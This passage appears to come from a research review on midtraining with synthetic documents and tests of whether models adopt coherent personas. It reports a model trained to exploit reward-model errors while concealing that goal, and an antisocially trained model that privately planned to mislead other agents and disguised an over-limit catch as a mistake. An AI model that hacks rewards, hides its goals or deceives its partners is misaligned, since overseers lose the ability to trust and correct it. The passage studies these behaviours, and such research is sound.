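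Midtraining was hard to get right. The team spent many weeks without positive results, and the model often lost much of its general ability. They think it helped to start from a pretrained model, because midtraining a model that had already learned to chat could damage its chat skills. Such damage can also distort a safety test, because a model that has forgotten how to use its tools may make up an excuse for not using them, which can look like a principled refusal. The researchers changed several things at once and mostly didn't test them separately, so their advice on midtraining rests more on experience than on evidence.

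### How sensible examples can teach a habit

Examples meant to teach a model a value can give it a habit instead, as one of Google DeepMind's failures shows. The researchers wanted Gemini to have "appropriate agency", which included asking for clarification when a request was unclear, so they generated examples in which it did so. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the finetuned model asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?"

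If every request in the training data is unclear, a model that always asks for clarification fits the data as well as one that asks only when necessary, so training doesn't teach the difference. Similarly, a developer who writes only about situations where Pell should save money could end up with a Pell that suggests cheaper alternatives to a funeral. The data should therefore also include cases where the trait makes no difference. Google DeepMind found that mixing in ordinary chat data helped with this lack of variety.

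It is hard to notice such a pattern by reading examples one at a time. The researchers therefore built a procedure to look for it across the whole dataset, in three steps:

1. A language model reads batches of examples and lists patterns that recur within each batch, in structure, rhetoric or behaviour.
2. The procedure merges duplicates and keeps only patterns that turned up in more than one scan.
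3. A model checks a larger sample for each remaining pattern and counts how often it appears, under both a loose and a strict definition.

The procedure showed, for example, that many answers began by validating the user's emotions. This seemed a plausible reason for the model's worse performance on the test with the delusional client, since sympathy can turn into agreement. After the researchers removed those examples and retrained, the model validated emotions in its opening sentence 20% of the time instead of 26%, but its score on the delusion test hardly changed. Removing answers that opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user reduced that pattern from 52% to 41%, again with little effect on the delusion score.

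Synthetic data can therefore give a model habits of style that a test of its values doesn't detect. In this experiment, the tendency to start by sympathising was also largely separate from the tendency to agree, which counts against assuming that the two cohere.

### Compassion for animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* compared documents with demonstrations as ways to teach a value. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the documents linking animal welfare to good results, and another on about as many questions with compassionate answers. They then tested both with 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and fictional species. A judge model scored the answers on up to 13 criteria, including whether they gave more weight to harm to many animals than to harm to a few.

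The model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. But the documents were much longer, with 5.12 million relevant tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 0.19 million for the answers, so we can't tell from these scores how much the format mattered.

Most of the advantage disappeared after further chat training unrelated to animals. The scores were 48% and 42% after 2,500 examples, and both were about 52% after 5,000. Oddly, both scores rose between those two points, which the researchers suspect is due to differences in structure between the datasets. Ordinary chat training also raised an untreated base model from 10% to between 17% and 20%, so the test partly measures skill at answering questions.

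The effect of the documents spread beyond animals. The researchers trained a control model on documents about urban density, produced in the same way. The animal-welfare model showed more compassion towards humans than the control did, although its documents never mentioned humans, and the difference remained after later chat training. The model showed no significant change in power-seeking, willingness to accept correction or resistance to attempts to get round its safety training.

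This looks like one trait becoming broader. It is much weaker evidence of a character, because compassion for people is closely related to compassion for animals, and the tests of more distant traits found no effect. The researchers also deliberately repeated phrases such as "sentient beings", the kind of pattern Google DeepMind tries to remove. A model that habitually brought up welfare would score some points on the animal test, which rewards answers that mention serious harm to animals unprompted. The model did pass control questions about things that only superficially resemble sentient beings, so it hadn't just learned to express concern for everything.

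### Descriptions of AI users

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, found that documents about other people had a much wider range of effects. They took 1,625 realistic uses of AI and generated a set of four documents for each, which differed mainly in the users' motives. In one set, a researcher reviews the literature to make findings accessible to practitioners. In the exploitative version, the researcher leaves out contrary evidence and misleads funders. In the other two, the researcher acts out of legitimate self-interest or simply wants to get the task done. The team trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each motive's 12,358 documents.

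The researchers focused on the models trained on helpful users (prosocial) and exploitative users (antisocial). In one test, the model had $10 and could send any part of it to another player. The game tripled whatever the model sent, and the other player could return some of the total. Sometimes a random device determined the amount returned instead. The researchers gave the model a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the returns from the other player or the device had been fair or exploitative.

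| Who decides the return | Earlier exchanges | Prosocial models send | Antisocial models send |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Fair | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| An AI user | Fair | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | Fair | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial models were reluctant to part with money, and evidently they also distrusted people, especially AI users. One would expect this of a model that had absorbed the documents' claims and acted on them.

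Other results are harder to explain by distrust. The antisocial models attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while no other model did so for more than 2%. A merely suspicious assistant would presumably refuse more often, but these models also gave more help with requests that really were malicious. Their average assistance score on those requests was 0.27, compared with 0.03 for the original model, which scored 0.87 on harmless requests.

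In the next experiment, five models shared a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month, every model chose how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubled, up to a maximum of 100 tons. Five copies of the original model still had fish after the full 12 months. When an antisocial model replaced one of them, all 15 groups ran out, after 3.7 months on average. In every run, the antisocial model privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. In one run, it decided to exceed an agreed limit by two tons because it could pass this off as a mistake. It then apologised and did it again. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of 15 groups still had fish after 12 months.

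The antisocial documents therefore described exploitative people, and the model behaved like one of them. This is close to what the persona selection model would predict. It goes well beyond the animal-welfare result because the behaviours that changed are less alike on the surface. Antisocial training also raised the model's scores for manipulative and callous traits on a personality questionnaire.

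Some of the antisocial documents may have shown assistants helping with the exploitation, but Kumar and colleagues produced another antisocial set with descriptions of the assistant's conduct suppressed, and it had broadly the same effects on beliefs and on the fishing game. Training on existing texts about misaligned AI gave different results. That model rarely accepted the antisocial claims about users, and 5 of 15 fishing groups that included it lasted the year. Two further sets of documents, which described good and bad luck that was nobody's fault, didn't produce the same suspicion of users, so the gloomy tone of the antisocial documents probably wasn't responsible for it.

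The new behaviour wasn't entirely consistent. Without any record of the other player, the antisocial models sent less than the prosocial ones, but both sent more than the original model. This is strange for models that also reported less trust in people. With AI users who had a fair record, prosocial and antisocial models both expected a return of roughly $15 if they sent the full $10, but they sent very different amounts. The researchers also pushed the models' internal activity along directions associated with different personas. This changed the transfers by at most nine cents, which is evidence against a simple switch of persona, though the researchers don't rule out persona mechanisms.

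Most of the main results held for a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, but some details differed. For instance, after an exploitative record, its prosocial version sent more to the device than its antisocial version did. Document training may also have damaged the models in general. Only 6 of 15 groups made up entirely of prosocial models lasted the year in the fishing game, compared with all five groups of the original model. Some models had trouble following the required format, and a short round of reinforcement learning only partly fixed this.

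Even when antisocial text made up only 1% of the training tokens and web text the rest, the model endorsed the antisocial description of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. The amount of money it sent depended less consistently on the share of antisocial text.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

All these documents concern the value or the people involved. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025, can work with data that concerns neither. The student usually trains on lists of numbers, as in the example of the teacher that was told to favour emerald, and the researchers discard any output that contains something else.

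This could happen for a simple mathematical reason if the two models start out identical. Let *θ* be their shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher gets its trait from a small change *d*, which makes its weights *θ* + *d*. For any prompt, let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step changes its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of this direction and *d* is *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. To first order, the step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the prompt is about numbers and the trait is about colours. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts with different weights, because its outputs then respond differently to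 weight changes.

The argument covers only small steps and gives no estimate of how large the effect on behaviour will be. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas many experiments only prompt the teacher. The evidence fits it only roughly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but cites recent work in which a trait passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that adding random noise to the weights of both models strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They think this means that structures in the weights unrelated to meaning play a crucial role.

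*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* presents the most serious challenge. LoRA's rank sets how many independent directions its added weights can use. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when the researchers finetuned all of the student's weights. They suggest that a restricted student has to match the teacher's numbers through a change that also affects its preferences, while a less restricted one can match them in other ways. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on LoRA, so whatever overlap it guarantees was apparently too small to matter in these experiments.

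The transferred preference also depended heavily on context, and in one case changing the name in the system prompt was enough to turn it on or off. The researchers finetuned a Qwen model, under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model. When tested with the same system prompt, the finetuned model mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers about animals. With Qwen's usual system prompt, the figure was about 1%, below the 9% for a model with no such training.

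These experiments tested one preference at a time, so it is less clear whether a teacher could pass on a whole profile this way. The mathematical argument applies to the teacher's change as a whole, so it allows for this, but it doesn't guarantee that every part of the profile would transfer. If *u* is the direction in the weights that would make a model more patient, the student's first step changes its patience in proportion to *u*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd*, which can be positive or negative. A student trained on number lists from Pell could become more frugal and slightly less patient.

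## How an experiment can tell a persona from separate habits

An experiment has to measure several traits, in situations where a persona and a set of separate habits would lead to different behaviour. A developer who measured only frugality would see a student model that became more frugal as a success, even if it also became slightly less patient. Researchers can also question a model about itself or examine its internal activity, but developers ultimately want to predict its behaviour.

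### Traits left out of training

The most direct test is to leave some of the character's traits out of training and check whether the model shows them anyway. If it does, the more thoroughly the developer excluded those traits, the stronger the evidence for a coherent persona.

An undemonstrated trait is one that the documents describe but that the assistant never acts on in any training example. For instance, the articles might call Pell patient, while none of its chat examples requires patience. If Pell still turns out to be patient, the model has turned a description into behavior. Berglund and colleagues found this hard to achieve, but it doesn't require a persona, because a model could form a separate habit from each description.

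An unmentioned trait is one that the intended character would have but that appears nowhere in the training data. Suppose no article or chat touches on flattery. A model that has inferred a character from Pell's thrift and candour can still predict that Pell wouldn't flatter a customer to win an order. A model with separate habits would have learned none about flattery, so its rate of flattery should not change, apart from some spillover in situations that resemble the training data. Success on unmentioned traits is therefore stronger evidence that the model inferred a character.

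The evidence is worthless if the held-out trait leaked into the training data. This can easily happen, because the model that writes the articles has also learned which traits usually accompany frugality and candor. It may show Pell declining to flatter someone even if the prompt doesn't ask for it. Researchers have to search the documents for every trait they claim to have held out, and they have to choose traits that aren't near-synonyms of the taught ones. Compassion for people, which rose after training on documents about animal welfare, is a doubtful case because it may be too similar to compassion for animals.

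*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) concludes that a model finetuned on a character can imitate it fluently while generalising only weakly in the ways one would expect if it held the character's beliefs. A good imitation of Pell's voice could therefore pass a test of style, so a held-out test should ask Pell to make decisions.

### An invented experiment

Suppose a developer chooses ten traits for Pell. The documents describe five of them, and a set of short chats demonstrates the same five. The other five are unmentioned. Before this training, the model acts in line with both sets of traits in 40% of test situations. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

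After training, the rate is 85% for the demonstrated traits and 65% for the held-out ones. The transfer ratio compares the two gains:

*T* = (*h* − *h*₀) / (*d* − *d*₀)

Here *d* and *h* are the rates for demonstrated and held-out traits after training, and *d*₀ and *h*₀ are the rates before it. Pell's ratio is 25/45, or 0.56, so held-out traits gained a little over half as much as demonstrated ones.

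The developer then trains a second copy of the original model on almost the same material, but divides the five traits among five unrelated assistants, each with its own name, maker and history. One is frugal, another is candid, and so on. The developer gives both copies the test under a neutral prompt that names none of these characters.

| Training data | Demonstrated traits | Held-out traits | Transfer ratio |
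|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | |
| Five traits in one character | 85% | 65% | 25/45 = 0.56 |
| The same five traits in unrelated characters | 84% | 45% | 5/44 = 0.11 |

Without the second copy, the 25-point gain could have several other explanations. Training on any carefully written text might make answers more thoughtful, the judge might favor a certain style, or the held-out traits might resemble the demonstrated ones. These explanations apply about equally to the scattered version, where the held-out traits gained only 5 points, so the remaining 20 points seem to come from presenting the traits as belonging to one character.

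The five unrelated characters need to resemble an assistant as much as Pell does, because otherwise they would pass on less of everything. *Story Imprinting* found that an assistant picks up more from characters who resemble it, even in subtle ways. Quirks transferred more readily from characters with ties to universities such as Yale than from otherwise identical characters with ties to less prestigious ones. The nearly equal rates for demonstrated traits, 85% and 84%, suggest that the five characters did not have this disadvantage.

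Even with this control, the model may not have inferred Pell's character. Its pretraining text contains many descriptions of well-behaved AI systems, so articles about a single frugal, candid and patient assistant could push it towards a general "good AI" stereotype, which also includes not flattering people. The scattered data would push it less, because no assistant in that data has more than one of these virtues. The model would still have adopted a persona, but one it already had available, and a developer who expected Pell's character would be wrong about the model wherever Pell differs from the stereotype.

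The developer can check whether the model has learned Pell's character or a stereotype of a good AI by testing held-out traits on which the two differ. A stereotypically good AI might recommend every safeguard it can think of, whereas Pell might advise against a backup service that costs more than the data is worth. The developer could also train another copy of the model on documents about a coherent but different character, say one that is lavish, tactful and brisk. If the model infers characters, each set of documents should strengthen the held-out traits of the character it describes. If both sets strengthen the same traits, the stereotype is the better explanation.

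The ratio is also uncertain. If each rate comes from 400 conversations, the standard error of the scattered version's 5-point gain is about 3.5 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. The 20-point gap between the two versions is nearly six standard errors. But these standard errors reflect only chance differences between conversations. Another training run on the same documents might give a different result, and five held-out traits are a small sample of the traits a character implies.

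An average can also hide differences between traits. A 65% average might mean that all five held-out traits rose to about 65%, as we would expect from a persona, or that two rose to 90%, one rose to 65% and two stayed at 40%, which looks more like spillover between similar traits. Because percentages are compressed near the top of the scale, it also helps to repeat the calculation with log odds. Here that gives ratios of 0.48 and 0.10, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the scale.

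### New formats

If Pell learned its values from articles and short chats, a developer can test it in long conversations or in agent tasks, such as managing a company's email. A persona should appear in all of these settings, with some adjustment to each. Separate habits should weaken as the format becomes less like the training data, some sooner than others.

*Story Imprinting* shows how to set up a test that can tell a persona from separate habits, in an experiment on helpers who respond to insults with bad advice. In training, a user asked for a story and the model wrote all of it in one reply. In testing, an auditor model played a user over several turns of ordinary conversation. The twelve test scenarios, on subjects such as cooking and home safety, were not among the 140 situations used for the stories. The paper contrasts this kind of transfer with that of a character who starts every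 utterance with "YEAH", a habit an assistant might pick up just by copying a word.

They also finetuned GPT-4.1 on harmless stories alone. This model gave rude users harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4.1 without finetuning, so training on stories was not enough to cause the behaviour. The baseline mattered more for Kimi-K2.6, which sometimes gave rude users harmful advice even without training on the harmful stories. In the transcripts the researchers checked, it had treated the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safe advice and reversed that advice. Without a baseline, they could have mistaken this sycophancy for revenge.

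Researchers also need to separately measure basic competence in the new format, because a model that uses its tools badly may fail for that reason alone.

### Conflicts between values

Pell's values will sometimes conflict. Candour favours reporting the overnight mistake, but thrift may not, because reporting it might mean paying an engineer's emergency call-out fee. A persona includes some way of weighing thrift against candour, and this should carry over from one subject to another. With separate habits, the decision should depend more on which cue is prominent, so mentioning the fee first or describing it at greater length could reverse the decision.

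A researcher can assume that the log odds of Pell speaking up are *ak* − *bm*, where *k* is the importance of what Pell would otherwise conceal and *m* is the money at stake. The researcher estimates *a* and *b* from dilemmas about computing, then uses them to predict Pell's choices about refunds or manuscripts. Accurate predictions support the idea that Pell has a coherent persona. If *a* and *b* differ for every subject, Pell doesn't have a single way of weighing the two values.

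A consistent ranking can have other causes. The documents may have stated the ranking outright, so Pell could be applying a memorised rule. Many dilemmas also have one answer that sounds more virtuous, which almost any chat model will choose. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tries to avoid this with 3,200 scenarios written from established psychological scales. Each scenario offers two sensible courses of action and a plausible reason for both. In a test of organisation, for example, the model can set up fixed categories before it starts or begin with a loose arrangement and adjust it along the way.

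### Pressure over many turns

A user who dislikes Pell's answer can argue, plead or complain for twenty turns. A coherent character should mostly hold firm, and any concessions should fit the character. Pell might agree to read the novelist's chapters again, but it wouldn't pretend to like them. If Pell has only separate habits, there is no particular reason to expect them to hold or fail together, so it might stop being candid after the third complaint but stay thrifty for all twenty turns.

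Longer conversations contain more failures even if the pressure has no effect. If Pell keeps to a value with probability 0.9 on each turn, it gets through five turns without a lapse only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. Researchers therefore need to compare conversations in which the user applies pressure with equally long ones in which the user doesn't. They should also include conversations in which the user is right. A model with a habit of never changing its mind will resist every manipulation, but a candid Pell should also admit an error when someone points it out.

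A collapse late in the conversation doesn't show that Pell lacked a persona at the start. According to the persona selection model, each out-of-character reply makes a different character more likely, so one concession can lead to a complete change of character. Recording when each trait failed is therefore more useful than scoring only the final answer.

### Changes of wording

A persona should stay the same when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. If Pell economises when a user asks it to keep costs down but not when the user mentions a tight budget, it has learned to respond to a phrase. Measuring a model's traits under two wordings and correlating the results can test for this, but the correlation can be badly inflated.

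Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, found a clear case of this with persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person. They varied 57 attributes, such as age or tolerance for risk, one at a time and measured how far each change shifted the model's preference between two answers. They tested seven pairs of small open models, each pairing a base model with a version that had further training. They then calculated a "gain" for each attribute on each type of question, where a gain of 2 means that the further training doubled the attribute's effect.

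In six of the pairs, the researchers compared the gains under two prompt templates with different wording and examples. The two patterns of gains correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 when the researchers subtracted the average gain from each pattern.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model scores 10, 11 and 12 on three traits under one wording and 12, 11 and 10 under another, so the strongest trait becomes the weakest. Without subtracting the mean, the correlation is Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² Σ*y*²) = 361/365, or 0.99, which does not reveal the reversal because every score is close to 11. Subtracting the mean leaves −1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, −1, which have a correlation of −1.

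The usual correlation coefficient subtracts each list's mean, but it has a similar weakness. Almost all chat models are presumably more honest than reckless, so the trait profiles of even two unrelated chat models will correlate. To find out whether Pell's own profile persists after rewording, a researcher should first subtract the average profile of comparable models, or the profile of a control model that wasn't trained on Pell.

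Rewording can also weaken every effect equally, which counts much less against a persona. In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues used the persona effects measured in a trained Qwen3 model to predict its effects under a new wording. Reused unchanged, the old effects explained 28% of the new ones, measured by squared size. Multiplying them all by a single number raised this to 81%. Using a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of question raised it only to 83%, so the new wording mostly changed the strength of the effects.

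Zhou and colleagues judged each pattern by how well it predicted answers to new questions. After the wording changed, newly fitted gains predicted answers better than the old pattern, rescaled by a single number, in all six pairs. When only the examples changed, the old pattern often remained useful. Similarity between patterns is therefore not enough to show that one can replace the other. The experiments tested prompting in models that had to choose between two fixed answers, so they don't show whether values acquired in training survive rewording.

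In the base models, a statement about one trait had only 2% to 10% of its usual effect when it was inserted into a full personal profile. Effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computation, but they suggest that a trait tested alone may behave quite differently as part of a character.

### Stable patterns in varied behaviour

A model that is patient in one setting and impatient in another may still have a persona. Psychologists faced this problem with people. For decades they tested whether people who are more conscientious than others in one situation are also more conscientious in the next, and they usually found low correlations. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argue that people's consistency lies in stable "if-then" patterns, such as reliably doing one thing in situation A and another in situation B.

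Their main evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Researchers observed each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded the child's behavior in five situations, such as being teased by a peer or praised by an adult. They scored each child relative to the others in the same situation, to remove the general tendency of children to be more aggressive when teased. One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. Another child's aggression was highest relative to the others when a peer was friendly.

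The researchers then compared each child's pattern across two separate sets of observations. The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. If the variation between situations had been noise, these averages would have been about zero. Averaging each child's behaviour over all five situations would have erased the patterns.

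A study of conscientiousness in 63 college students supports the same conclusion. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their if-then patterns were much more stable. The correlation measuring this stability was close to 0.5 for them and negligible for the others.

Liu and colleagues found something similar in nine language models. They measured 20 patterns of behaviour in four settings: choosing for themselves, giving everyday advice, recommending how to do a task, and doing the task. Within a setting, a model's profile across these patterns was almost the same in both halves of the scenarios, with an average correlation of 0.93. Between settings, the correlations averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. The two advice settings were the most alike. The models' behaviour therefore differed reliably between settings.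 If these are correlations between raw profiles, though, some of the agreement between settings may reflect what all chat models have in common.

Averaging Pell's patience across settings could therefore hide a consistent character, such as one that is patient with beginners and brisk with experts. But a stable if-then pattern does not establish a persona, because separate habits are if-then patterns too. Establishing a persona also requires a short description that covers many of the patterns and predicts new ones.

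Mischel and Shoda recommend defining situations by their psychological features instead of by places or activities. Knowing how a child behaves during woodworking does little to predict how the child behaves elsewhere, but someone who is sensitive to rejection may be upset wherever criticism occurs. A researcher could similarly test whether Pell behaves differently when nobody is likely to notice a mistake, and whether the same difference appears with rented computers, refunds and manuscripts. If it does, one fact about Pell's character explains its conduct in three kinds of work.

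### Correlations between traits

Researchers can also compare many models, or many training runs of one model. If frugality and candour come from a common character, models with more of one should tend to have more of the other, whereas if they are separate habits, the two should be only weakly correlated.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, made a comparison of this kind on a large scale. They analysed 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models. For each record, they calculated 318 features of what the agent did and the language it used, and adjusted them for the task and for the software that ran the agent. They kept a feature only if it passed three checks:

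- Two random halves of a model's records on the same task gave similar averages (a corrected correlation of at least 0.7).
- Differences between models on one task tended to recur on others (an average correlation of at least 0.3).
- Differences between models made up at least 10% of the remaining variation.

Only 79 features passed. Some differences between models therefore persist across tasks, but the selection makes it hard to say how consistent the models are overall. A behaviour that separates models one way on software tasks and another way in conversation fails the second check, yet it could be the kind of if-then pattern that Mischel and Shoda consider part of personality.

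Correlations across models can also arise without personas. Suppose half of all developers train their models on a dataset that teaches candour and patience as two separate habits, and the other half don't. Candour and patience will then be correlated across models, even though neither trait depends on the other in any of them. If instead every model had the same coherent character, the traits would hardly vary from model to model, so there would be no correlation to find even though they all had personas.

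Training runs from the same starting model avoid some of these problems, especially if the researcher randomly chooses which traits each run teaches. Suppose forty copies of a model are each trained on a random half of Pell's traits. If candour is higher in the copies trained on frugality, regardless of what else they were trained on, the frugality training probably caused it. Repeating the same training forty times would be less informative, because some runs may learn every trait better than others, which would make otherwise unrelated traits correlate.

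### What factor analysis can show

With many traits, there are too many pairs to interpret separately. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that could account for the correlations. It treats a model's score on trait *j* as

*x*ⱼ = λⱼ₁*f*₁ + … + λⱼₖ*f*ₖ + *e*ⱼ

The factors *f* affect many traits. Each loading λ is the strength of one factor's effect on trait *j*, and *e*ⱼ is specific to that trait. With a single factor and standardised scores, loadings of 0.8 for frugality and 0.6 for candour imply a correlation of 0.48 between the two traits.

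Zhao and colleagues found six factors in their 79 features. Two concern actions ("planful" and "deliberate"), and four concern language ("talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and "absolutist"). People also differ along several dimensions, yet each person has one personality, so six factors don't mean that each model has six separate habits or six personas. A model's position on all six could be a short description of its character if it predicted what the model does in new situations.

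The choice of method also determines some of the results. Zhao and colleagues used a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated within each group, so their analysis could not have found that planful models are also more deliberate. Researchers also partly choose the number of factors. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a standard procedure suggested 19 factors for the answers to 240 statements. The researchers kept five, because that solution retained the most statements and replicated best when they split the data. The five factors explained 31.2% of the variance.

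A factor's name may also be wrong. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and analysed the scores with a related method. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance. Further analysis linked this component partly to how readily a model claims to have inner experiences and partly to a preference for socially desirable answers, although its size alone might suggest one broad trait underlying everything from empathy to mindfulness. A developer who found one large factor behind Pell's virtues would need to rule out a similar tendency to give answers that sound good.

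*Persona Cartography* (2026) changes traits directly, using LoRA to train sets of weights, or adapters, that strengthen or weaken each of five personality traits from human psychology, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. Across six models, applying an adapter more strongly generally moved its trait further. The effects of combined adapters also roughly added up, which suggests that a model can take on unusual mixtures of traits.

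Traits learned from documents may still be connected, because the researchers trained each adapter to change a particular trait, whereas articles about Pell present several traits together and the model has to infer what connects them. The study also found four factors in records of the models' behaviour: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. These are mostly differences in conversational style, so they are weak evidence about whether a model that learns frugality also becomes more candid. To test that, a researcher would have to train a model on Pell's frugality alone and check whether its candour changes.

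## Whether models act on traits that were described but never demonstrated

Some of the best evidence on undemonstrated traits comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret goal so that teams of auditors could practise finding it. The goal was to get high scores from a reward model, the automatic grader used in reinforcement learning, by exploiting its errors. The trained model learned about these errors from synthetic documents, and its later training demonstrated how to exploit only some of them. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and published the model and its training data.

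### Fifty-two flaws in a grader

The documents describe 52 supposed biases of reward models. For example, they claim that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whatever the dish, and to sports answers that ask about the user's favourite teams. They also claim that health advice scores lower if it tells the user to see a doctor.

After training on these documents, the model received chat training that demonstrated 46 of the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues held five others back from this training. The remaining one, a penalty for admitting that flawed training affects a model's behaviour, was part of a separate training round that taught the model to conceal its goal.

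To produce the chat data, the researchers had the model write six responses to each of many ordinary requests, four of them under an instruction to maximise its reward. They scored each response by the number of biases it exploited and paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest. They discarded any example in which a held-out bias appeared or could have appeared. They then trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair, here the higher-scoring one, more likely relative to the other.

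The test used 100 requests for each of ten biases, five demonstrated and five held out. Exploiting the bias would be plainly out of place in each request, as when a user asks for a traditional Caesar salad dressing. DPO increased exploitation of both groups of biases, so the model was acting on some that had been described but never demonstrated in a chat example. Berglund and colleagues had rarely managed to get older models to do this.

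By contrast, supervised finetuning on the high-scoring responses alone increased the demonstrated biases but reduced the held-out ones to below their level after training on the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter was imperfect. For example, if adding chocolate is a held-out bias and the filter misses a request for pancakes where neither response adds chocolate, supervised finetuning teaches the model to leave chocolate out. DPO trains the model on the differences between the two responses, so the missing chocolate has little effect. The model can still learn from other differences that exploiting biases is better than ignoring them.

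### One objective or a memorised list

The documents described the five held-out biases in the same way as the 46 demonstrated ones. A model could therefore show the held-out biases by learning to do whatever the documents associated with a high score, without having a general goal of pleasing reward models. The biases would still be more than unconnected habits, because training on the 46 made the other five more likely, but they might be connected only because the same documents described them.

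A general goal should also extend to biases that aren't on the list. To test this, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new preference of reward models, such as one for bullet points. They then asked the model about an unrelated article and checked whether its answer followed the preference. Control versions attributed the preference to others, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model with the general goal of earning high rewards should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to reward models.

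The Llama model showed only a small gap between reward models and other sources, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. In the original experiment's model, a version of Claude Haiku, the gap grew by 11 percentage points over training. This is some evidence that the Haiku model learned a general objective, but a memorised list would explain the Llama model's behaviour about as well as a general objective would.

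Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature, a recurring pattern of activity, that was active when the Llama model exploited quite different biases, such as adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films or urging the user to vote. It was also active when the model read the original documents. This suggests that the model had connected the biases internally. But in the original Llama the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, so it doesn't cleanly represent a goal. One would also expect a shared feature if the model had grouped all 52 biases into a single category.

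The experiment is good evidence that a model can act on traits that were described but never demonstrated, at least when it has practised many others from the same documents. It is much weaker evidence about traits the documents never mentioned, because only the news articles tested these, and even there the prompt supplied the description.

### Rules found only in the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how much documents add when demonstrations cover only part of what the documents describe. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages according to a charter. Seven clauses determine the choice of crew, including one that requires a crew to be skilled enough for the voyage and one that gives priority, between otherwise equal crews, to the one with fewer voyages that year. The documents describe a clerk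 whose only aim is to apply the charter exactly.

The researchers then trained the model on chat examples in which the clerk followed the charter, but only five of the clauses affected the outcome. The other two appeared only in the documents. One bars crews that have already completed three voyages that week, and the other breaks certain ties in favour of the crew with more deferrals that quarter. A model that had adopted the persona of the clerk described in the documents would apply these two clauses as readily as the rest.

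The models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the documents. On the two held-out clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose the right crew 53% of the time after training on the documents, compared with 19% for a control model trained on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents clearly had some effect, but neither model reliably applied the whole charter.

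Part of that effect came from examples inside the documents. About half of the documents worked through a specific case, so they showed clerks applying the held-out clauses even though the model had never done so in a chat. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for those two clauses with the same amount of descriptive text, the gains shrank in both models. Even the descriptive text included some illustration, such as a memo that explains the tie-break by comparing a crew with three deferrals to a crew with one. Description without any examples might therefore achieve even less.

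A second experiment used an imaginary programming language, Python 4, with eight unusual rules. Chat examples demonstrated four of them, such as ending every line with two semicolons. The other four, such as writing "AND" and "OR" in capitals, appeared only in the documents, some of which included code. The table shows how often models followed the rules before any demonstrations and after training on 1,024 chat examples, most of them Python 4 solutions. The larger models received more documents.

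| Model | Demonstrated rules, before | Demonstrated rules, after | Held-out rules, before | Held-out rules, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% | 83% | 48% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 88% | 60% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% | 91% | 75% | 50% |

Documents alone led models to follow held-out rules, which no chat had demonstrated, in up to three quarters of cases. Models that had not read the documents almost never followed them. But demonstrations of other rules then removed much of this effect. According to the inference argument, each example should have made a competent Python 4 programmer more likely, so the models should have followed the held-out rules more often. Baines and colleagues describe the decline as surprising.

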